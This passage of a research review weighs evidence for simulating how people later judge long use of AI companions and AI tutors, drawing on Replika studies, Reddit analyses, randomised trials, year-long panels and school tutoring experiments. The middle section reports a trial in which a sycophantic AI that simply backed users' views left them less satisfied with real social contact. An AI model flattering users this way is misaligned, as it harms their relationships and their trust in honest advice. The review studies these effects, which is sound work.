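(Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

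If lonely-sounding posts rose from 3% to 4% among Replika users and from 3% to 3.4% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points. The actual estimates were of this size or somewhat larger:

| Posts that sounded | Compared with users of other chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
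| Depressed | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine increases were statistically significant. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people.

These results are a warning sign, but the method can't rule out other explanations. Someone whose partner dies may install Replika and start writing about loneliness in the same month. Matching on the previous year's posts wouldn't correct for this, because the bereavement hadn't happened yet. In Aalto University's summary, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers say that interviewees often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup, and that the study doesn't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad.

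Another difficulty is that the "before" year ends with a person's first post on a Replika forum, and some people may have used Replika throughout that year. The researchers identified users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that began just before Luka removed a popular feature. Some people probably joined the forum to complain or mourn, so for them the comparison would partly measure the effect of losing the companion they knew.

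The Reddit results don't show how users later judged having a companion, because a person can sound lonelier and still be glad to have one. The team also interviewed 18 users of various companions, who did give opinions. One woman aged between 18 and 24 said Replika had taught her to stop rushing into decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends. Her interview doesn't show whether she will regret this at 35, which is the kind of question a developer wants a simulator to answer.

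### Grief after a companion changed

In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, Luka removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had returned their users' advances now suggested changing the subject. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version, but Sex and Psychology, a website about relationship research, reports that long-time users found the restored feature tamer.

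De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. The average number of negative posts a day rose from 23 before the Replika update to 141 after it. Much of the increase came from people posting more, as total daily posts rose from 93 to 374, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar increase in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

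Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63. To check the automated labels, the researchers read 100 posts their software had classified as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's Replika. Posts classified as joyful also increased, but mostly because of jokes, irony, nostalgia and tips for getting around the filter. A developer who scored a simulator on such labels could therefore reward it for predicting happiness that users didn't feel.

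These posts show how people felt during the first few weeks. Later, in Lopez Torres's second interviews, some users reported that their companion had returned to normal, while others felt they had to start again. A simulator that made everyone recover at the same rate, or made nobody recover, would miss this difference.

Other parts of the research measure how users expect to feel. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the loss of various things. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. In another study, companion users imagined an update to their app. Their expected mourning averaged 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion only became better at language, and 40 if it also became able to love hundreds of other people.

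People often overestimate how strongly they will feel, so these numbers may be too high. Many people interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' attitudes to love with AI, said losing their chat records would not affect them strongly.

The table shows which studies recorded what users thought after living with a companion.

| Source | People | Time covered | What it recorded |
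|---|---|---|---|
| *My chatbot companion* | 18 people with established friendships | One interview, looking back | Later judgement |
| Skjuve's thesis (new users) | 25 in interviews, 28 in questionnaires | Apparently three months | Early judgement |
| Lopez Torres | 20 users, of whom 13 replied again | About a year between interviews | Later judgement |
| Yuan and colleagues (Reddit) | 1,984 users | One year before and one year after | Language |
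| Yuan and colleagues (interviews) | 18 users | One interview | Judgement after varying lengths of use |
| De Freitas and colleagues (Reddit) | 3,784 people who posted | Two months | Mood and language |
| De Freitas and colleagues (survey about loss) | 120 users | One survey | Expected grief |
| XiaoIce's developers | One user in each example | Nine weeks; 31 minutes | Use and mood |

About 50 people in these studies judged their established use in retrospect, and few of them had used a companion for more than two or three years. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) attributes the small number of studies partly to researchers' limited access to data from companion apps.

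### Why are these users only partial ground truth?

The largest gap in the evidence from long-term users is that it leaves out the people who left. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion. Half rate it 6 out of 7, half rate it 3, and nobody changes their mind. Each year, half of the remaining dissatisfied users leave.

| Year | Still using it | Average rating among current users | Average rating among everyone who started |
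|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 750 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 625 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 531 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

A survey of current users would suggest that people grow fonder of their companions over time, so a developer would mark a simulator wrong for correctly predicting no change. Departures can also bias the average downwards, because some satisfied people leave when they no longer need a companion. One of Lopez Torres's participants started dating and said the companion had then stopped meeting a need.

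Even a fairly good response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the 13 of the 20 people who answered Lopez Torres in 2023 had rated their experience 5 out of 7 on average. The average for all 20 would be 3.6 if the other seven had all said 1, and 5.7 if they had all said 7.

Early users who post about their AI companions online are also unusual. More than half of Lopez Torres's participants called themselves technology enthusiasts. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users from Replika forums, who on average felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not than to a close relative. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers thought they might be more reclusive than most people. All of them had chosen the product, so their answers don't show what would happen to people who drifted into companionship through a general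 assistant.

Someone who felt betrayed in 2023 may remember her first year with Replika as worse than it was. Her memory is then unreliable evidence of how she felt in 2021, but her present opinion is still real. A forecast of users' later judgements should therefore include any effect of memory on them. The distortion becomes an error only when a developer uses her account to establish how her life went.

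Finally, Replika itself changed. Users' opinions in 2023 reflect a regulator's order, Luka's response and a new language model, as well as the effects of companionship. The 25-year-old's companion will change in different ways.

### How to score a simulator against these users

A developer could test the simulator using Lopez Torres's two rounds of interviews. With the participants' consent, the developer would give it each person's 2022 interview and a description of Replika at that time. The simulator would then answer the 2023 questions as that person, including whether they still used the companion, how much it mattered and how their view of it had changed. People could rate the real and simulated answers on the same scales without knowing which were real.

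Running the test twice would be useful. In one version, the simulator would be given no information from after the first interview. In the other, it would also be given an account of what Luka did in early 2023. If its answers were much better in the second version, it could predict people's reactions to an event but not the event itself, and a forecast for 2036 requires predicting both.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone stays, the developer could use the Brier score:

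score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for people who stay and 0 for those who leave. Lower scores are better. If 16 of 20 people stayed, a forecast of 80% for everyone would score 0.16. A simulator that gave everyone a 95% chance of staying would score about 0.18, so its optimism would make it worse than the group average. To show that it knew anything about individuals, it would have to score below 0.16.

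Twenty people are too few to separate good simulators from mediocre ones. Even if all 16 really stayed, the share of similar users who stay could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The test could still expose a simulator that predicted that everyone would stay happily or leave in regret.

The Reddit histories that Yuan and colleagues collected could be used for a larger test. Researchers could give a simulator a user's posts from the first year, have it generate posts for the second, and apply the same classifiers to the real and simulated posts. That would show whether the simulator predicts changes in language, but not whether people are glad they had a companion.

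Leakage, where a model has information about the outcome that it shouldn't have, is a serious problem in both tests. Users discussed the 2023 changes on public forums, and researchers later published parts of their interviews. A recent model's training data may include the fact that many users were heartbroken, even if the developer leaves this out of the prompt. Removing names wouldn't help, because the model could identify the episode from a description of the app.

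A model with a knowledge cutoff before February 2023 would avoid most of this leakage, but it would also be much weaker than current ones. With a newer model, the developer could check whether it can complete published quotations from their opening words, and exclude those it completes correctly. Failing to complete a quotation wouldn't prove that it was absent from the training data, though. Unpublished parts of the interviews would be safer, and the developer could compare the model's scores on published and unpublished answers. A much better score on the published ones would suggest that the model had memorised them.

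None of the simulators described so far has passed such a test. Companies could make a better test possible by drawing a random sample of people from their sign-up records, including those who closed their accounts, and letting independent researchers contact them. For Xiaoice, the sample could include people who joined in 2014 and left within a month, and any who still talk to it. Researchers could ask them all what they think now, then give a simulator only what the company knew about them when they joined and have it predict their answers.

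## What have trials and year-long panels of chatbot users found?

Recent trials and panel surveys give a developer better outcome data for scoring a simulator than the small groups of Replika users do. They have hundreds or thousands of participants, and the trials assigned people to groups at random. But the trials lasted only two to four weeks and the panels about a year, so they can test a simulator's predictions for the start of the 25-year-old's decade but not for the rest of it.

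### Giving people a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. However, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, because with fewer than 80 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger.

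Guingrich and Graziano also describe a larger trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Fang's team randomly assigned each person a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and either text or one of two voices. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so both changes might have happened without one. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how long to spend, so the trial cannot show whether longer use was the cause.

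Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth to measure its effects on users. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to make it joke, express emotion and claim experiences of its own. Subtracting them made the model colder and more formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By the end, people with the warmer, relationship-seeking versions were no better or worse off emotionally or socially than people with the colder, relationship-avoiding ones.

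Participants whom Kirk and colleagues had assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Relative to them, the political group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. This suggests that the personal conversations brought no benefit rather than causing harm, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the month-long and single-conversation studies.

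Flattery seems to matter more. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI that supported their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, or were assigned no AI. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and came closer to turning to the AI for advice as readily as to friends and family. The researchers tracked these two outcomes weekly but surveyed the group without an assigned AI only at the start and end, so the results don't show that people would have been better off with neither AI.

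### Taking AI away

A month with an unfamiliar chatbot may reveal little about people who have relied on one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. A randomly chosen group stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the most common assistants. The design resembles the Facebook experiment that Steinhardt recommended as a model.

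The longer break made people less lonely and led them to see others in person more often. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not companionship. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work.

The reduction in loneliness was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, though it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. This is the most informative result from these trials about long use, but it is only suggestive, because people who adopted ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways that affect how they respond to a break.

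There are also reasons to treat the main result cautiously. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and Zhao and colleagues corrected for this on the assumption that the recorded data account for who dropped out. People knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, while the others could earn less than $6. The team had planned for an effect about three times as large as the one it found.

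The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations. A change of 0.1 would move someone in the middle of a group past about 4% of the others.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day | Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day | Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
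| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic AI, compared with neutral AI | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic AI, compared with neutral AI | Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking AI, compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional health | 0.00 | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking AI, compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Social health | +0.04 | No |
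| Kirk and colleagues | Personal topics, compared with political ones | Emotional health | −0.06 | Yes |

### Following people for a year

Panels last longer than trials and record what people choose to do, but cause is harder to establish because participants aren't assigned to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 979 people completed all four surveys, and 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time.

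Repeated surveys let researchers ask which change tends to come first. In simplified form, they estimate two equations:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now + other influences

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now + other influences.

If b is positive, people who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier at the next survey than their present loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonelier people tend to increase their use.

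Folk and Dunn found evidence that loneliness predicted more chatbot use and that chatbot use predicted more loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They describe the analyses as exploratory.

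Knowing which change came first doesn't rule out a common cause. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house or breaking up, but slowly worsening depression could lead someone first to a chatbot and then to greater isolation without any such event.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use Character.AI, a companion product where people chat with invented characters. They reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

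The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company, but the estimated effect on well-being through this route is small. More intense chatbot use went with less time with other people (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and more time with other people went with higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives −0.026, so an increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use went with a drop of less than 0.03 standard deviations in well-being by this route. The study measured time with other people only at the second survey, so it can't show whether chatbot use or the loss of company came first.

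The 439 were also not a random sample of the original participants. Almost 60% of that group had left the recruitment platform, and people who began with lower well-being were more likely to answer again. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences but acknowledge that unrecorded ones could remain. To predict the second survey's average, a simulator would have to predict who answers as well as what they say.

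### Why do the results differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from when researchers questioned participants. In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt 0.20 standard deviations less lonely immediately after each daily session with a chatbot. That is compatible with finding no difference after three or four weeks, because the effect of a pleasant conversation can wear off by the next morning. Guingrich and Graziano also found a temporary change. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three.

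Taking part in a study can itself reduce loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people in the control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, new users of a chatbot called Luda Lee became less lonely within two weeks and less socially anxious within four. But this was a quasi-experiment without random assignment, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot and how much from being studied.

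The trials also compared AI use with different alternatives. Guingrich and Graziano compared adding ten minutes of Replika to people's days with adding ten minutes of word games, and neither would take much time away from friends. Zhao and colleagues removed every common assistant from people who had built their routines around one, so participants had to find other ways to get help, including asking someone. Both studies can therefore be right, even though one found no effect on loneliness and the other found a small one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes another comparison, from Dunn's research. Students randomly assigned to talk to a supportive chatbot did no better than students who kept a journal, and loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student.

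The people studied also differed. Most participants in the British trial had not used AI for company in the previous year, whereas Character.AI's users had sought out its characters. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that companion users with small social networks who looked to the AI for emotional support had lower well-being. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues found that the strength of people's social networks did not change the main effects of sycophancy. In the Replika trial, people with more signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness and low self-esteem, did not report a larger social impact than others. A simulation that treats every lonely user as fragile would therefore conflict with both trials.

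"Loneliness" can mean several things. Dunn thinks that feelings of emotional isolation change more easily than a settled sense of connection to others, which would explain why the panel's two measures diverged. Sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with their social interactions without reducing the time they spent with others. A developer who asks simulated users only whether they are lonely could miss these distinctions.

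### What should a simulator reproduce?

A developer could put simulated people through the same studies, with the same chatbots and questions, and look for these patterns:

- Average effects are small, mostly 0.2 standard deviations or less.
- The pleasure of talking to a relationship-seeking AI fades while the wish to keep talking to it grows.
- People with the same AI change in opposite directions.
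- Loneliness leads to more chatbot use, and more use may lead to more loneliness.
- Some people drift into companionship from other uses, while others quit.

Small effects are hard to forecast usefully. Predicting no effect for all seven results in the table would give a typical error of only 0.11 standard deviations. A simulator that got the direction of every effect right but tripled its size would be twice as far off. The developer should also compare effects in the original units, because simulated people can vary less than real people, which inflates standardised effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in satisfaction of 0.19 points on a 7-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations. If the standard deviation among simulated people were only 45% of the real one, the same 0.19 points would appear as 0.44 standard deviations.

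Kirk and colleagues tested change over time in the most detail. On a 100-point scale, people initially rated relationship-seeking versions of an AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness about conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones, while people's sense that the AI understood them fell. Simulated users who rarely get bored would probably not show the decline in enjoyment, and those whose feelings are too consistent would stop wanting the AI as soon as they liked it less.

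The trial's design may partly explain the growing sadness, since most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The participants knew when the study would end, so a developer should tell the simulated users too and check whether their sadness rises at the same point. If it rises steadily from the first day, the simulator has matched the average for the wrong reason.

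To study individuals, Kirk and colleagues classified people by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

The researchers call the last pattern a signal of dependency. However, wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% of people would show both by chance (0.68 × 0.41). The observed 23% is therefore not evidence of a distinct group of dependent users. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. A simulator should reproduce all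 four shares and the difference between groups.

Even these figures describe how people changed, not how the AI changed each of them, because nobody can observe the same person with and without it in the same month. Zhao and colleagues asked people how their social lives had changed during the two weeks without AI. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed results. People can be wrong about what caused a change, but a simulator that produced only improvements would be too uniform.

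A single person may also experience opposing effects. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a short study with three surveys, feeling supported by AI predicted lower loneliness later. It also predicted greater social anxiety, which predicted greater loneliness. The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI support caused either change, but it gives developers a reason to record the intermediate steps in a simulated life as well as the outcome.

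When loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, whether they spiral upward for ten years depends on how strong the links are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the two equations above half of any unusual loneliness or use carries over to the next survey (a = c = 0.5), and each unit of one adds 0.05 units to the other (b = d = 0.05). If something makes a woman one unit lonelier than usual, she is still 0.5 units lonelier than usual after four months and 0.2525 after eight. Without the feedback from chatbot use, she would be 0.25 units lonelier after eight months, so the feedback adds almost nothing.

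The loop grows without limit only if b × d exceeds (1 − a) × (1 − c). With the same carry-over, and with b and d equal, each would have to be above 0.5. Evidence that loneliness and use affect each other is therefore far from enough to justify a simulator in which every lonely user gets steadily lonelier. Before simulating a decade, the developer should estimate the four numbers from the simulated surveys and compare them with those from a real panel.

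A simulation also has to let the way a person uses a chatbot change. In the Character.AI panel, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for initial companionship use. But 108 of the 439 had stopped. If a developer specifies in the prompt that the simulated woman talks to her companion every day for ten years, the simulator cannot predict that she might leave.

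### Did the studies ask people for an overall judgement?

Most of these outcomes concern how people felt or what they did. The Replika trial came closer to measuring how people judge the experience afterwards. It asked them to rate the chatbot's effect on their social interactions and relationships from "very harmful" to "very helpful". By day 21, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike rated its effect much more positively (a correlation of 0.71). But three weeks is early for such a judgement, and the questions didn't cover other parts of people's lives.

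What people do after a study can also hint at how they judge the experience. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had continued with Replika for at least a few days, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. In the British trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Neither choice shows whether people were glad of the experience, since someone may say goodbye out of politeness or keep using a chatbot they think is bad for them.

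In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults interviewed about their romantic relationships with AI thought the relationships had been good for them. One man said his companion had helped him manage anxiety so well that he had stopped taking medication and going to therapy. He saw this as a benefit, but might not if the anxiety came back.

None of the trials or panels follows people for several years. Researchers could extend the Character.AI panel with little extra work by adding one question to a third survey: "Looking back, are you glad you used it?" They would also need to ask people who had quit, and to keep their own contact details for participants, since the recruitment platform lost more than half of the original participants within about a year. A developer could then give a simulator each person's first two sets of answers and have it predict their answer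 to the new question.

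## Can anyone forecast how adults will judge a childhood taught by AI?

Suppose a seven-year-old boy starts doing most of his schoolwork with an AI tutor in 2026, and his school wants to know whether he will be glad of it at 25, in 2044. Nobody can forecast this with any confidence yet, and a simulator has even less information to work from than it does for the 25-year-old with the AI companion.

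An adult can at least write down what she wants from life before an AI companion changes her. A seven-year-old boy has no considered view of what an education is for, so the earlier question of whether to trust the younger or the older self hardly arises. Only the adult he becomes can judge his schooling, and that schooling will have helped to form him.

Tutoring may raise his standards as well as his abilities. Suppose people rate their education as

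5 + what they can do − what they think they should be able to do.

If the tutor brings him to 7 on some scale of ability and leads him to expect 7, he rates his education 5. With only human teachers, he might have reached 6, expected 5 and rated his education 6. He would then give the lower rating to the schooling that taught him more. A randomised trial that compared tutored and untutored pupils at age 25 wouldn't solve this problem, because the two groups might have learned to expect different things. The boy also can't repeat primary school to see what he missed, whereas the woman could spend a summer mostly among people to see what she had been missing.

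He will also have more than one tutor to judge. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, from Stanford University, warns that a tool may look different by the time researchers publish an evaluation of it. If his school replaces the tutor once a year, he will have had 11 by age 18.

A simulated 25-year-old would probably judge an AI-taught childhood by the standards of 2026, because nearly every adult who wrote the model's training text had human teachers.

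### What happens when the AI is taken away?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, held at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

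The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Marks are out of 100.

| Practice with | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
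| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks but did not significantly change exam marks. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and its answers were right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless think GPT Base did harm mainly because pupils used it as a crutch, rather than because its mistakes misled them. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would make them better tutors but also more useful to pupils who only want the answer.

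The pupils didn't notice the effect. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam because of it. If pupils misjudge a lesson an hour after it ends, their ratings are poor evidence of what they will think of it at 25. A developer who trained a tutor on those ratings could make the tutor worse.

Later trials are more encouraging, though summaries of them can be misleading. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in research syntheses about AI in education, all of which had reached positive conclusions. A more selective review is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, which accepted 52 papers as strong evidence of cause and effect. These are some of its results for school pupils:

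| Pupils | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Google's Guided Learning in half of maths lessons for eight weeks, against ordinary lessons | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| 770 in Taiwan, high school | Practice problems chosen to suit each pupil for five months, against a fixed order | Scores without AI 0.15 standard deviations higher |
| 6,997 in the United States, grades 6–8 | A maths platform with an AI tutor, against the same platform without one | No overall gain on a later test |
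| 344 in England, aged 14–15 | Studying texts with a chatbot, against taking notes | Note-takers understood and remembered more |
| 58 in the United States, high school | An interactive AI textbook, against a digital textbook | Higher scores at once and three to seven days later |

The Taiwanese pupils all had the same AI tutor, so their result shows the value of putting problems in a better order, not the value of AI tutoring as a whole. The English pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, although they learned least with it.

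Much depends on what the AI replaces. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which 165 British pupils chatted with either a human maths tutor or Google's LearnLM. The LearnLM group solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for the group with human tutors. However, expert tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted. They approved 76.4% with almost no changes and edited or rewrote the rest. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that positive studies of adaptive learning software often include extras such as teacher training, or compare the software with something weak, such as problems in random order.

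Dropouts are another difficulty. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI platform, with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at 16. Medly's users scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but 31% of the 929 pupils never took the final test, including 33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group. If the extra dropouts in the comparison group were weak pupils, the trial understates Medly's benefit, and if they were strong pupils, it overstates it.

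The longest gap Walker and colleagues give between using AI and taking a test is 45 days, in a trial with 85 Brazilian undergraduates. Students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while those who used traditional resources spent 5.8 hours and did better on the surprise test of the concepts. For school pupils, the longest stated gap is three to seven days. The boy's judgement is 18 years away, nearly 150 times the 45-day gap.

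Test scores may also fail to measure what he will care about. In a semester-long trial in Turkey that Walker and colleagues describe, researchers gave teachers an AI chatbot for planning lessons and writing materials. The teachers' pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the chatbot and average exam scores didn't change. A man of 25 could have earned good marks and still resent schooling that put him off learning.

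### Can a language model play a child who doesn't know the answer?

To simulate the boy's education, a model has to imitate a child who makes mistakes, learns from some lessons, forgets others and gets bored. But the model can already do primary-school maths. A real pupil who copies an answer from GPT Base misses the practice he needed, while a model playing that pupil can still solve the exam problem unless something prevents it.

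Telling a language model to answer like a child of a certain age is not a reliable way to simulate one. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 language models 489 maths and reading questions from a national test of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Without special instructions, the strong models beat the average pupil in every grade. Telling them to answer like a pupil in a given grade changed their scores, but no combination of model and instructions matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades.

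Models simulate students better when the researcher specifies what each student doesn't know. Lu and Wang (2024) gave GPT-4 profiles of 45 imaginary students, listing the ideas each had mastered or confused, and had it answer 20 multiple-choice questions as each student. The results correlated highly with those of real college students, and many of the same questions were difficult for both groups. This method could help a teacher check a quiz, but the researchers supplied the confusions, whereas a forecast would have to predict which confusions students would have after ten years of AI tutoring.

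Sonkar and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on examples of algebra misconceptions learned to reproduce them, but also got worse at problems where the misconceptions didn't apply. A real child who mishandles negative numbers can usually still add positive ones. Mixing correct solutions into the training examples reduced the models' decline on those other problems.

It may be safer to keep the pupil's knowledge outside the language model. Tutoring software has long done this with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill. After a correct answer,

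new probability = m(1 − s) ÷ [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g],

where m is the old probability of mastery, s is the chance of a slip by someone who has mastered the skill, and g is the chance of a lucky guess by someone who hasn't. If m = 0.4, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a correct answer raises the probability to 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75. If a pupil who still lacks the skill has a 20% chance of learning it from the exercise, the probability rises again to 0.80.

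A simulator could use such numbers to decide whether the boy gets a problem right, and use the language model only to write what he says. But the standard version assumes that pupils never forget. If he loses 30% of his skills each summer, 0.80 becomes 0.56 by September. The developer would need real data to choose that 30%, and separate rates for a child who works through a hint and one who copies the answer, the difference that mattered most in the Turkish maths trial.

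Boredom is probably harder to simulate. Simulated people tend to be too enthusiastic, so a simulated pupil might keep working long after a real one would have stopped to play a game. They also tend to vary less than real people (variance compression), so a simulation could miss the children who fall far behind. Theater-Stage-Judge's results by age don't help here because they concern the AI's replies, not how children learn.

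As a modest first test, a developer could put simulated pupils through the Turkish sessions. If the simulation is accurate, the pupils should ask for answers, do better in practice, and do worse in the exam without noticing. An unpublished trial would be a better test, because the model could not have seen the results in training.

### Estimating adult outcomes from school results

Economists can estimate long-run effects without simulating anyone, using a method called the surrogate index. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) tested it on a job-training programme in California and found that employment and earnings in the first six quarters accurately predicted the programme's effects over nine years.

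For schools, the method would need two sets of data. One follows earlier pupils into adulthood and shows how their school results relate to their later lives. The other is a trial of the tutor that measures the same school results but ends early. Suppose the earlier pupils' records give

income at 30 = £10,000 + £150 × maths score + £50 × days attended per year.

In the trial, tutored pupils average a score of 64 and attend for 172 days, while the others average 60 and attend for 170. The tutor's estimated effect on income at 30 is then

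(4 × £150) + (2 × £50) = £700 a year.

This is right only if the trial compares similar groups, the tutor affects income only through the measured results, and a given set of results predicts the same income for today's pupils as it did for earlier ones.

AI tutoring could break both conditions. Suppose that by 2049, when the boy is 30, AI does most routine calculation and a point in maths is worth £50 instead of £150. The estimate falls to £300. If the tutor also left pupils less willing to struggle with a hard problem alone, and this costs them £1,000 a year, the true effect is a net loss of £700. The trial would reveal this only if the researchers had measured persistence.

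Some school results no longer mean what they used to. One study that Walker and colleagues cite used 3.2 million records from the maths platform ALEKS. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on unsupervised practice problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot. On supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to problems based on graphs, which were harder to paste. Good homework marks may therefore predict less about a pupil's knowledge than they did in 2021. In the Turkish maths trial, a surrogate index would have forecast a benefit from GPT Base if it used practice marks, but harm if it used exam marks.

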